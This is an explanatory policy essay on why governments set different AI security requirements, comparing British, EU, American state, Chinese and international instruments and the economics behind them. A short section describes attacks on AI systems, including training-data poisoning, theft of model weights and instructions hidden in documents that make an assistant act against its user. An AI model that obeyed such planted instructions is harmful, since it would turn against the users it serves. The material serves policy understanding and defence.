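# Why governments set different AI security requirements

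## What an AI security requirement is and what governments can vary

An AI security requirement is a public authority's rule or recommendation on how the people who build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems should protect the models, their data and the surrounding systems from attack, theft and manipulation. Some governments have put these requirements into voluntary guidelines, and others into sector rules or statutes. The texts are hard to compare, partly because officials use the word "security" for several different things and because a long list of requirements may have no legal force.

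### Security, safety and national security

AI safety is broader than AI security. It means preventing harm from AI systems whatever the cause, including misuse, accidents and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, defines both terms in its glossary. A system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It is secure if it can resist technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code. National security is the protection of a state against hostile powers, terrorists and similar threats, and AI is relevant to it largely as a tool that such people might use.

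Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give examples that separate security from safety. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but insecure because a hacker can take control of it remotely. A medical AI system may keep every intruder away from its data and still harm patients because of biases it learned in training. In national security, a terrorist group could use a model that works as intended, and that nobody has tampered with, to help design a chemical weapon, which better protection of the developer's servers would not prevent.

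Lin and colleagues also use an example from network engineering to explain why safety measures do not ensure security. Alice sends Bob a message *m* with a checksum, CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the formula to the message he receives and compares his result with the checksum. If noise on the line has garbled the message, the numbers will almost always differ. But an attacker who rewrites the message can also compute a new checksum, and Bob will not detect the change. To protect against an attacker, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Testing an AI model under ordinary conditions is similar to using a checksum, because it finds faults that arise by chance, while an attacker looks for inputs that the testers never tried. Lin and colleagues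 therefore associate safety regulation with testing before release, and security regulation with cybersecurity standards and incident response.

Some definitions separate AI safety from AI security by intent, so that safety covers only unintended harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes malicious misuse under safety. This wider sense works better for comparing governments, because lawmakers tend to deal with misuse and accidents together. For example, California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, names "both malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk.

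Security and safety affect each other. A hijacked car may crash, and a chatbot that treats all its input as reliable is easier to manipulate. Measures for one can also weaken the other. Making a model's workings visible helps engineers find faults but may also help attackers find weaknesses. In its 2024 consultation, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the British technology department called cyber security "an essential precondition for the safety of AI systems". But it limited its proposals to cyber risks *to* AI, and left wider safety and cyber risks *from* AI to other parts of government.

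The UK government did not keep to that distinction for long. The consultation led to its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January, which treats AI security as a subset of cyber security. Two weeks later the same department used "security" in a different sense when it renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. Some technology experts were not reassured and saw a shift from safety to national security, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply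 concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

In defence and other fields where a failure can kill, engineers have long used "safety" to refer to established methods of showing that a system is dependable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies have made the term less strict, and that broad tests of what a model can do are replacing those methods even for military uses.

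*The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at the University of Oxford, is a tool countries can use to assess themselves. It distinguishes risks to AI systems, attacks that use AI, and broader risks such as disinformation, which is a workable way to sort government documents. In the strict sense, AI security covers only risks to AI systems, though a single law may deal with all three categories.

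Chinese documents need extra care because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is an English translation of a national standard for generative AI services by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Chinese drafters used "basic security requirements" in their own English title, but the translators chose "safety" because the text deals mostly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with sabotage. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer from a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts 31 "security risks" in the standard, some of them closer to what English speakers call safety. *Anquan* has an even broader meaning in a draft standard on training data, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence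 Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. There it covers people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. A Chinese "AI security" rule may therefore cover very different things from a British rule of the same name.

### Weights, compute and the frontier

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a number, called a model weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the final weights contain what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who copies the files containing its weights can run it on suitable computers.

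Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. These open-weight models are valuable to researchers and smaller companies, but developers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards more easily. A duty to keep weights secret makes no sense for such models, and the corresponding passage in the Californian law covers only unreleased weights.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a legal blog. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to do that many. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts.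 But it is only a proxy for what they care about, and perhaps a weakening one, because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from refining models after the main training run and from using more computing when the models are run. Training compute also doesn't measure how well a company guards its servers.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, but definitions differ beyond that. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) distinguishes definitions that compare a model with the most advanced ones of the day, those that also require a danger to public safety, and legal definitions based on training compute. It also notes the view of critics who regard the term as hype that distracts from present harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability and deliberately sets no compute figure because the frontier moves.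 California's legislators did set a compute threshold. A threshold is the size, cost or capability at which a duty begins to apply. A definition by capability keeps up with the technology but may leave a company unsure whether the law applies to it. A fixed compute threshold is clear at the outset but will cover more and more ordinary models as computing becomes cheaper.

### Threats over the life of a system

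Attackers can target an AI system before the model is trained. In data poisoning, they plant malicious material in the training data so that the finished system performs badly or behaves as they wish. Developers who collect data from public sources may discover the material only after training, if at all.

Once a model is trained, its weights are worth stealing. An intruder or a disloyal employee may copy them, and an outsider who can query the model may try to reconstruct it from its answers.

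When the system is in use, attacks come through its inputs. For example, an attacker can slightly alter an image so that a model misclassifies it, or hide instructions in a document that make an AI assistant act against its user's interests. Attackers can also use inputs to extract private information about the training data.

Compromised suppliers are a danger at every stage. Few organisations make all the parts of their own AI systems, and a tampered dataset, software component or ready-made model can let an attacker bypass otherwise sound defences.

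The stage at which an attack happens affects whom governments choose to regulate. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can control who uses it, but has almost no way to check whether someone poisoned the training data years earlier. Only the developer could have kept a record of that data. The British code therefore has separate provisions for developers, for "system operators" who deploy AI in their organisations, and for data custodians, and it covers a system from design to disposal.

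Deciding what to require of them is harder, because the science of defence is young. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, reviews 415 publications from 2013 to 2023 for the British government. It includes only work on deliberate attacks against the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems, and leaves out bias and safety in general. About 60% of the academic papers presented attacks by someone with complete knowledge of the target model, and a quarter assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. The reviewers considered both assumptions unrealistic. They found no evaluation of the defences outside the laboratory, and no sign that anyone had deployed them. Defences may well have improved since 2023, but with evidence like this a government cannot easily require a system to be immune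 to poisoning and then check that it is. The British code includes a provision that developers and operators shall design systems to withstand attacks, but much of the rest concerns procedure, such as where the training data came from, who assessed the risks and whether anyone tested the system before release.

### Scope, scale and force

Governments can vary many features of a rule. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) classifies AI regulation in five jurisdictions by eleven features, including the sanctions, the kind of enforcement, and whether the rule applies before or after harm occurs. For security requirements, most of the features that matter concern scope, scale and force.

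Scope is the range of systems, actors and risks that a rule covers. A government may regulate a technology, such as generative AI, or a use, such as medical diagnosis. It may write one rule for the whole economy or leave each sector to its own regulator. Even a wide scope usually has gaps. The British code covers all AI systems, from frontier models to a small firm's tools, but it is not meant for academics whose systems will not be used outside research. Businesses that sell models but do not develop or deploy them probably fall outside it too.

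Scale is how much a policy demands, how much money and staff support it, and how heavy its penalties are. Recording the source of a dataset takes little money or staff time, while hiring independent specialists to attack a system before each release takes much more. GCSCC's 59 indicators of readiness include whether the state has allocated resources to its AI cybersecurity policy and whether its regulators have the skills to supervise compliance. A statute can fall short on skills if the office in charge has nobody who can read a security audit.

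Force is whether anyone can make an organisation comply, and what penalty they can use. Published advice has the least force. An example is the guidelines for secure AI development that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued with foreign partners in November 2023. A voluntary code is more exact but no more binding. The British one uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but a company may disregard either. Enforceable soft law is stronger. It is guidance that has no statutory force but comes from a body that can act against those who ignore it. A bank, for example, has good reason to follow its supervisor's guidance even where no statute requires it, because the supervisor has other powers over the bank. The Chinese standard for generative AI services seems to belong roughly in this category. It supports the registration, testing and evaluation of services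 and is a reference for the departments that oversee them, though CSET doubts that those departments can enforce its stricter parts. Binding mandates have the most force. They are legal duties with a penalty for breach, which may be a fine, a court order to halt a system or, in some countries, a criminal charge.

The word "regulation" is used for both binding rules and voluntary guidance. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* contrasts the British government's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which contained no binding requirements, with the European Union's AI Act, which has financial penalties. People who mistake guidance for law may trust products that nobody was required to secure. A voluntary code is also sometimes an early stage of a law on the same subject. Britain published a code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018 and later based enforceable security requirements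 on it.

A broad rule may therefore be weaker than a narrow one. The British AI code applies to a hospital with a chatbot as well as to the developer of a frontier model, but it is voluntary for both. The Californian law applies only to developers of models above a high compute threshold, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. Those few companies must publish, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights, and the state's attorney general can sue them if they don't or if they break their own published commitments. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it.

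## What governments already agree on

Governments that regulate AI in very different ways have signed many of the same international texts. The oldest is a principle that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019. Three more texts followed in late 2023, from national cybersecurity agencies, a summit at Bletchley Park and the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies. AI companies then made commitments in Seoul in May 2024. None of these texts is enforceable.

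### Security: from a principle to practical advice

Principle 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should work appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or "other adverse conditions", which presumably include an attack. In May 2024 ministers from the member governments added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

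The OECD can adopt Decisions, which bind its members, but for AI it chose a Recommendation, a political commitment that governments should do their best to keep. By December 2023, all 38 members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had joined it, according to the OECD. China and India had not, although both belong to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation. Principle 1.4 uses words such as "appropriately" and "unreasonable", which governments can interpret differently, so one with a voluntary code and one that fines companies can both claim to follow it.

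The cybersecurity agencies were more specific in their guidelines of November 2023. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote them with America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, according to the NCSC press release *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The countries were the G7 members, Australia, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, Israel, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea.

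NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Under the guidelines, a software company that wants to build a product on another developer's model should first assess that developer's security. If it downloads the model, it should scan and isolate the weights as it would any untrusted code, because loading them could let an attacker run commands on its computers. It should also record where its training data came from and be able to restore a clean version of the system after an attack. For a critical product, it should have another supplier ready in case the first doesn't meet its security requirements.

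The agencies also want whoever provides a component to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, who can seldom check it themselves. If the provider cannot remove a risk, it should warn users and explain how to use the component safely. This is much closer to a rule than Principle 1.4 is, because it gives particular tasks to particular organisations. But the agencies offer all of the guidelines as advice, accept that some will not apply to every organisation, and disclaim liability for any damage that their use may cause. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 17 outside contributors, which may be one reason the advice resembles good industry practice.

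In 2026 a smaller group of these agencies extended the advice to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May, together with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance covers both attacks on agents and risks from the agents' own behaviour, according to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, a notice from New Zealand's agency. Cybersecurity agencies are therefore now advising on some harms that need no attacker, which are a matter of safety as much as security. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, highlights the recommendations to build in security controls from the outset and to give agents lower-risk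 tasks first.

The heads of the Five Eyes agencies followed this in June with a call to action on frontier AI. They were worried about attackers who use advanced models to find and exploit weaknesses in any kind of software, and warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported. According to NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI*, they urged organisations in fairly general terms to assess their risks, get basic cybersecurity right, give their security chiefs authority and money, and keep up with new guidance. The advice covers defending against AI-enabled attacks and adds little on how to protect the models themselves.

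### Safety: Bletchley, Hiroshima and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies proportionate to them.

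The declaration allows for differences between national rules, recognising that countries' approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It includes nothing on protecting model weights or training data. It covers cybersecurity as a field in which a powerful model might do damage, but hardly mentions the security that the model itself needs.

Two days before the summit opened, the G7 leaders had agreed on a more detailed text, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The sixth of its eleven voluntary actions is about security. Under it, developers should keep model weights in a secure environment that few people can access, run a process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and have a programme for detecting disloyal insiders. They should protect unreleased weights much as they protect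 their most valuable trade secrets. The G7 left each jurisdiction free to implement the code in its own way, and presented it as interim guidance for companies while governments worked on more lasting rules.

Many more governments than companies have taken up the Hiroshima code. Japan launched a group of supporting countries in 2024, and it had 66 members by March 2026, according to the *Hiroshima AI Process* page of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy organisation that takes part in the process. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to publish reports through the OECD on how they apply the code, but only 25 had done so by early May 2026.

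At the end of that month OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the reporting system and listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. The list included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School. It did not include Anthropic or Google, though both had reported in the first round. In the reports, organisations describe their own practices. CAIDP has called on the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

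Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, including firms from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, according to the British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among the signatories.

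Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document stating which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to invest in protecting unreleased weights against intruders and insiders. These promises are demanding as written, but each company chooses its own thresholds, and outside graders have given most of the leading signatories poor marks for keeping their promises.

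At the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the EU agreed on a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU agreed on a ministerial statement (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

The table compares nine of the countries that signed at Bletchley. The OECD column gives the position in December 2023.

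| Country | OECD principle | 2023 agency guidelines | Bletchley Declaration | G7 member behind the Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | No | Yes | Yes | No |
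| China | No | No | Yes | No |
| India | No | No | Yes | No |

Governments agree most widely that advanced AI could be dangerous. Fewer have endorsed advice on how to secure it, and neither China nor India is among them. Chinese developers don't necessarily reject the advice, since Zhipu.ai made the same promise about unreleased weights as its American competitors.

Later summits have focused less on safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign its declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security, so the British refusal, at least, is poor evidence that agreement on security had broken down. India hosted the next meeting, in 2026, as the AI Impact Summit. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for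 Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a general move at these summits towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, but its main finding is that rules for frontier models have meanwhile grown more alike.

### Agreement on how to govern a model, but not on what to govern

CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six were American state bills: California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S 2630. The other three were the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. The EU's code is voluntary and explains how companies can meet broadly worded duties in the EU's AI Act.

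Four measures appear in all nine texts. Developers must (or should, in the voluntary texts) write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. Security measures, such as controls on access to weights, appear in every text except Anthropic's. CSIS finds this omission surprising, and it is more so because Anthropic had accepted such measures at the Seoul summit.

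The frameworks differ much more in what they cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, while SB 1047 would also have applied to auditors and the operators of large computing clusters. The main American threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and the EU's strictest duties begin at 10^25. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen more between the two thresholds.

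Governments also define risk differently. All the American bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most include loss of control over the AI. The EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The current American bills define a catastrophe as at least 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the EU, a company may have to report a single death or a serious cybersecurity breach. Two governments can therefore require the same kind of safety framework but disagree about which companies need one or what it should contain.

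CSIS regards the four measures as an emerging global baseline, but that seems too strong a claim for this sample. Six of the nine frameworks come from American states whose legislators coordinated with one another, and Anthropic drafted its proposal to influence these debates. The comparison includes no Asian government's rules and omits the British code on AI security. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were missing from the process. The finding is better evidence of agreement among American states, the EU and the largest developers than of global agreement.

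The shared measures are also mostly procedural. The Seoul pledge not to deploy a model that is too dangerous has not become a common legal duty, and New York's legislators removed a similar obligation from the RAISE Act before it became law. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model generally because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. CSIS considers the decision consistent with the Seoul commitments, but notes that no authority could have compelled it and another company might have chosen differently.

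CSIS thinks the similarities are unlikely to come from the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to spread its rules abroad through the size of its market. In its view, the first influential document on governing frontier AI was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order's compute threshold became the reference point for most of the state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules for frontier models at about the same time.

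CSIS attributes the convergence to "coevolution", in which the same people and companies helped shape several sets of rules at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 in California and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, vice-chaired another group on the code and co-wrote the expert report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Many of the same civil society organisations took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and some shared funders. Because so few firms can build frontier models, legislators everywhere heard largely from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

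This is good evidence of how ideas travelled, but not of how much each influence mattered. CSIS acknowledges that EU policy may have played some part, and a company already preparing for the EU's rules would have had less reason to oppose similar ones in California.

The history of the bills also suggests that legislators converged on what the companies would accept. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but none of the newer bills in the comparison does. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost their mandatory outside evaluations amid industry opposition. After SB 53 passed in its milder form, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it, which CSIS describes as a possible "lock-in effect". Industry has not won every time, though. Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluations in the law it approved in 2026.

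## How a government chooses between guidance, sector rules and law

Companies that develop AI already have reasons to protect it. If a developer's model weights leak, it loses something that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and customers may leave a service that is repeatedly hacked. A government that wants to intervene should be able to explain why those reasons are too weak and why a particular policy instrument would do better.

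### Why companies may spend too little on security

Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), argued that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them do not suffer from the failure. For example, American banks had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually avoid refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure, which left the customer with the loss. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff knew that complaints would not be taken seriously and grew careless.

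If attackers extract patients' records from a hospital's AI assistant, the harm falls mainly on the patients, and the developer of the underlying model may lose very little. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Anderson and Moore compared insecure computers to air pollution for this reason.

Buyers could in principle correct this by paying more for secure products, but they usually can't tell which products those are. Anderson and Moore borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500. No owner of a good car will accept that, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers similarly won't pay extra for security they can't check, so a developer who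 invests in it gains little.

The UK government found some evidence of this among buyers of AI. It commissioned a survey of 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it, and 39% said they didn't expect AI companies to build in any particular security features. Another 33% were unsure. Nearly half had no AI-specific security practices, though some of them may have had good general ones.

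None of this shows that a government would do better. In *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010), Moore pointed out that perfect security isn't desirable, since society could end online banking fraud by giving up online banking but would be worse off. He also argued that rules set in advance work badly when the regulator doesn't know how much harm to expect or what the minimum standard should be, and he thought both problems applied to cybersecurity. Letting victims sue afterwards works badly when courts don't always hold the responsible firm liable, or when the firm can't pay.

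Moore therefore favoured making companies disclose their breaches. American states that passed such laws for personal data saw a small but statistically significant fall in identity fraud. But disclosure doesn't remove externalities, because a company may report a breach and still leave others to bear the cost. Moore was writing about ordinary software, but information on AI breaches seems to be at least as scarce. A risk assessment for the British government listed 22 attacks on AI systems, of which only a few were real incidents and the rest were demonstrations.

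### The British appraisal: a code first, perhaps a law later

In May 2024 the UK government published the reasoning behind its proposed code of practice. Officials had judged each option by seven criteria:

- value for money
- likely effectiveness, and whether anyone could measure it
- barriers to implementation
- unintended consequences
- consistency with other countries' approaches
- effects on particular groups and on competition
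- effects on innovation

Several of the options would only have given people more information. The government decided against new guidance for developers because the National Cyber Security Centre had already published some, and a code could set out more specific actions. It rejected guidance for consumers because it thought they should not be the first to bear the burden of keeping AI secure. An awareness campaign might have taught businesses what to ask of their suppliers, but officials thought a code would achieve more, since users have less to do if developers have already secured their products. Officials left open whether businesses needed further guidance alongside the code.

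Another option was a form in which AI companies would tell customers what they had done to secure a product. This would have dealt directly with the used-car problem. The government dropped it because it would involve extra work and possible legal liability, and would not necessarily improve security more than a code would. The point about liability is debatable, because customers have more reason to believe a company's statement if the company could be held liable if it is false.

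The government also declined to create a certification scheme. It wanted industry to lead any such scheme and other countries to agree on the requirements first. Another reason for caution is that certificates can mislead. Moore cites payment terminals that were certified as tamper-proof but that researchers defeated with paper clips.

Regulation remained "under consideration". The government said it needed to understand the evidence more fully, and that international agreement on basic requirements should come first. It preferred to write a voluntary code and submit it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an industry-led body, as the basis for a global standard. Companies could then compete on security, and testing firms would have requirements to check products against.

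These are mostly reasons to wait, and they would no longer apply once the evidence and the standard existed. It is hard to judge how close the decision was because the published appraisal contains no scores or cost estimates and does not assess each option against the seven criteria.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reported that 80% of the 116 people and organisations who answered the question supported the plan for a code and a standard. Some of the 11% who opposed it wanted mandatory requirements immediately. The department cited the scale of support as its reason for not imposing them. But the result is weak evidence for or against a law, because the department did not ask whether respondents preferred the code and standard to a law, and many of the responses came from trade and membership bodies.

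In the same document, ministers promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". They therefore planned to use a voluntary instrument for most companies and a law for a few.

### The European appraisal: law for high-risk systems

The European Commission published its impact assessment in April 2021, with its proposal for the AI Act. The assessment was broader than the British appraisal because it covered safety and fundamental rights as well as security. The Commission compared five options with doing nothing. The costs in the table are its estimates of the maximum AI suppliers would pay to comply by 2025.

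| Option | Maximum compliance cost | Commission's main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion, depending on uptake | Suppliers of the riskiest systems might not apply |
| Separate laws for particular sectors or uses | No estimate | Well fitted to each use, but late and incomplete |
| One law for high-risk AI | €100 million to €500 million | Puts the cost where the danger is greatest |
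| The same law, with voluntary codes for other AI | As above, plus whatever companies take on voluntarily | Preferred |
| One law for all AI | About €3 billion | Protects people best, but costs too much for harmless uses |

The voluntary label would have been stricter than the British code, because authorities could have punished a company that used the label and broke its conditions. The Commission still judged it no better than doing nothing on three of its four objectives: protecting people, giving companies legal certainty and improving enforcement. It expected a slight improvement on the fourth, a single European market. It doubted a label would satisfy public opinion, and thought some member states might then pass their own laws. A company selling across Europe could have faced several incompatible sets of rules.

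This argument is much weaker in Britain, where one parliament can legislate for the whole national market. The Commission and the British government were also both concerned about consistency, but the Commission wanted to legislate before its member states did, while the British government was reluctant to act before other countries had agreed on a standard.

The Commission based its estimate of compliance costs on figures from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Devenyi, Georgiev and de Pierrefeu, 2021), which combine the working time that each requirement would take with average wages. For one AI system, requirements on data would cost €2,763, documentation €4,390 and information for users €3,627, or about €10,800 in total. The Commission assumed that companies would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000.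 It put the average cost of developing a system at €170,000 and the share spent on compliance at roughly 4–5%.

It then applied this share to a high forecast of AI investment, €65 billion in 2025, and got about €3 billion. It assumed that only 5–15% of AI applications would count as high-risk, which reduced the total to between €100 million and €500 million. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) adds that checking compliance could cost another 2–5% of investment in high-risk AI.

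The estimate leaves out the €10,733 it would cost to make a system robust and accurate, which the Commission's list of requirements put under the same heading as security. This is about as much as the other three requirements together. The estimate excludes this amount because companies following good practice would already be spending it. But the economic case for intervening is that many companies spend too little on security. If that is right, the law would cost more, and change companies' practices more, than the headline figure suggests.

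A much higher figure of 17% was also circulating at the time, probably because it included different items. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* took that figure from the same study. Adding the cost of robustness and €7,764 for human oversight by the system's user brings the total to €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000.

Critics also questioned the assumption that about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Voss, a member of the European Parliament, objected that the definition of high-risk AI was too broad for that share and asked for a substitute assessment. The total cost is sensitive to this share, and the Commission's own method would give a maximum of about €900 million if it were 30%. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act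 Cost Europe* (2021) predicted high costs even before counting effects such as lost investment in start-ups.

Small companies would feel the cost most. The European Commission put the average yearly value added of a firm with fewer than ten employees at €69,000, so complying for a single high-risk system could take about a tenth of it. The Commission planned free advice and testing facilities but accepted that these would not fully offset the cost. The estimates also depended on the law working as planned, and in 2025 the Commission warned that missing technical standards and delays in appointing national authorities could make compliance significantly more expensive.

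The largest gap is in the estimates of benefits. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, reproduced a table of benefits from the draft that lists fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable". The Commission could therefore compare the costs of its options, but it could not show that the benefits of its preferred option exceeded the costs. The British government had published no figures for costs or benefits.

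### What speaks for each instrument

Guidance and voluntary codes are quick to produce, and a department can revise them without asking parliament, which is valuable while nobody knows which defences work. Industry experts may also speak more freely about a text that cannot lead to a fine. The main weakness is that the companies that most need the advice may be the least likely to follow it. A code can also take a long time to become law. techUK, a British trade association, said the move from voluntary code to regulation took about eight years for connected consumer devices. That figure must include some of the work before the code, because the code came out in 2018 and techUK was writing in 2024.

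Sector rules use regulators' existing expertise and powers. A medical regulator knows what happens in a hospital when a diagnostic system fails, and may already be able to take a product off the market. The Commission conceded that a law written for one use would probably reduce the risks of that use better than a general law would. But regulators in different sectors may impose conflicting requirements on the same model, and a developer outside every regulated sector may face no requirements.

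A general law applies even to companies that would rather not comply, and it prevents careless firms from undercutting those that pay for security. It can give companies certainty about what they must do. Its penalties can also make up for the fact that a company bears only part of the damage from a breach. But a law is slow to pass and hard to reverse, and if legislators choose the wrong standard, every company it covers has to bear the cost of complying.

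Legislators can reduce that danger by regulating procedures instead of technology. American bank regulators, for example, required banks to have a written security programme without specifying which products to use. Such rules go out of date slowly and are fairly easy to check, but they do not guarantee good security. Moore described the record of compliance-driven security as "at best a qualified failure".

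A law also needs people to enforce it. The Commission thought each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, depending on what it already had. One person could probably examine only a few AI systems in depth.

Terms from international relations theory help describe the options between guidance and law. Theorists call an agreement "hard" when its obligations are binding and precise and a third party, such as a court, can interpret and enforce them. It becomes softer as any of these features weakens. States often prefer soft agreements because they are easier to reach, leave room for compromise and can change as the parties learn more. Soft treaties also let states avoid giving up sovereignty to a foreign court. Governments making rules at home don't have this concern, but uncertainty affects them in the same way.

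The features can also vary separately. The British code is fairly precise but not binding, while a statute can be binding and leave the details to later standards. The UK government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment*, which dealt with AI in general, considered a similar middle option between purely advisory principles and a central AI regulator, in which existing regulators would have a legal duty to take the principles into account.

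### When a mandate pays: an invented example

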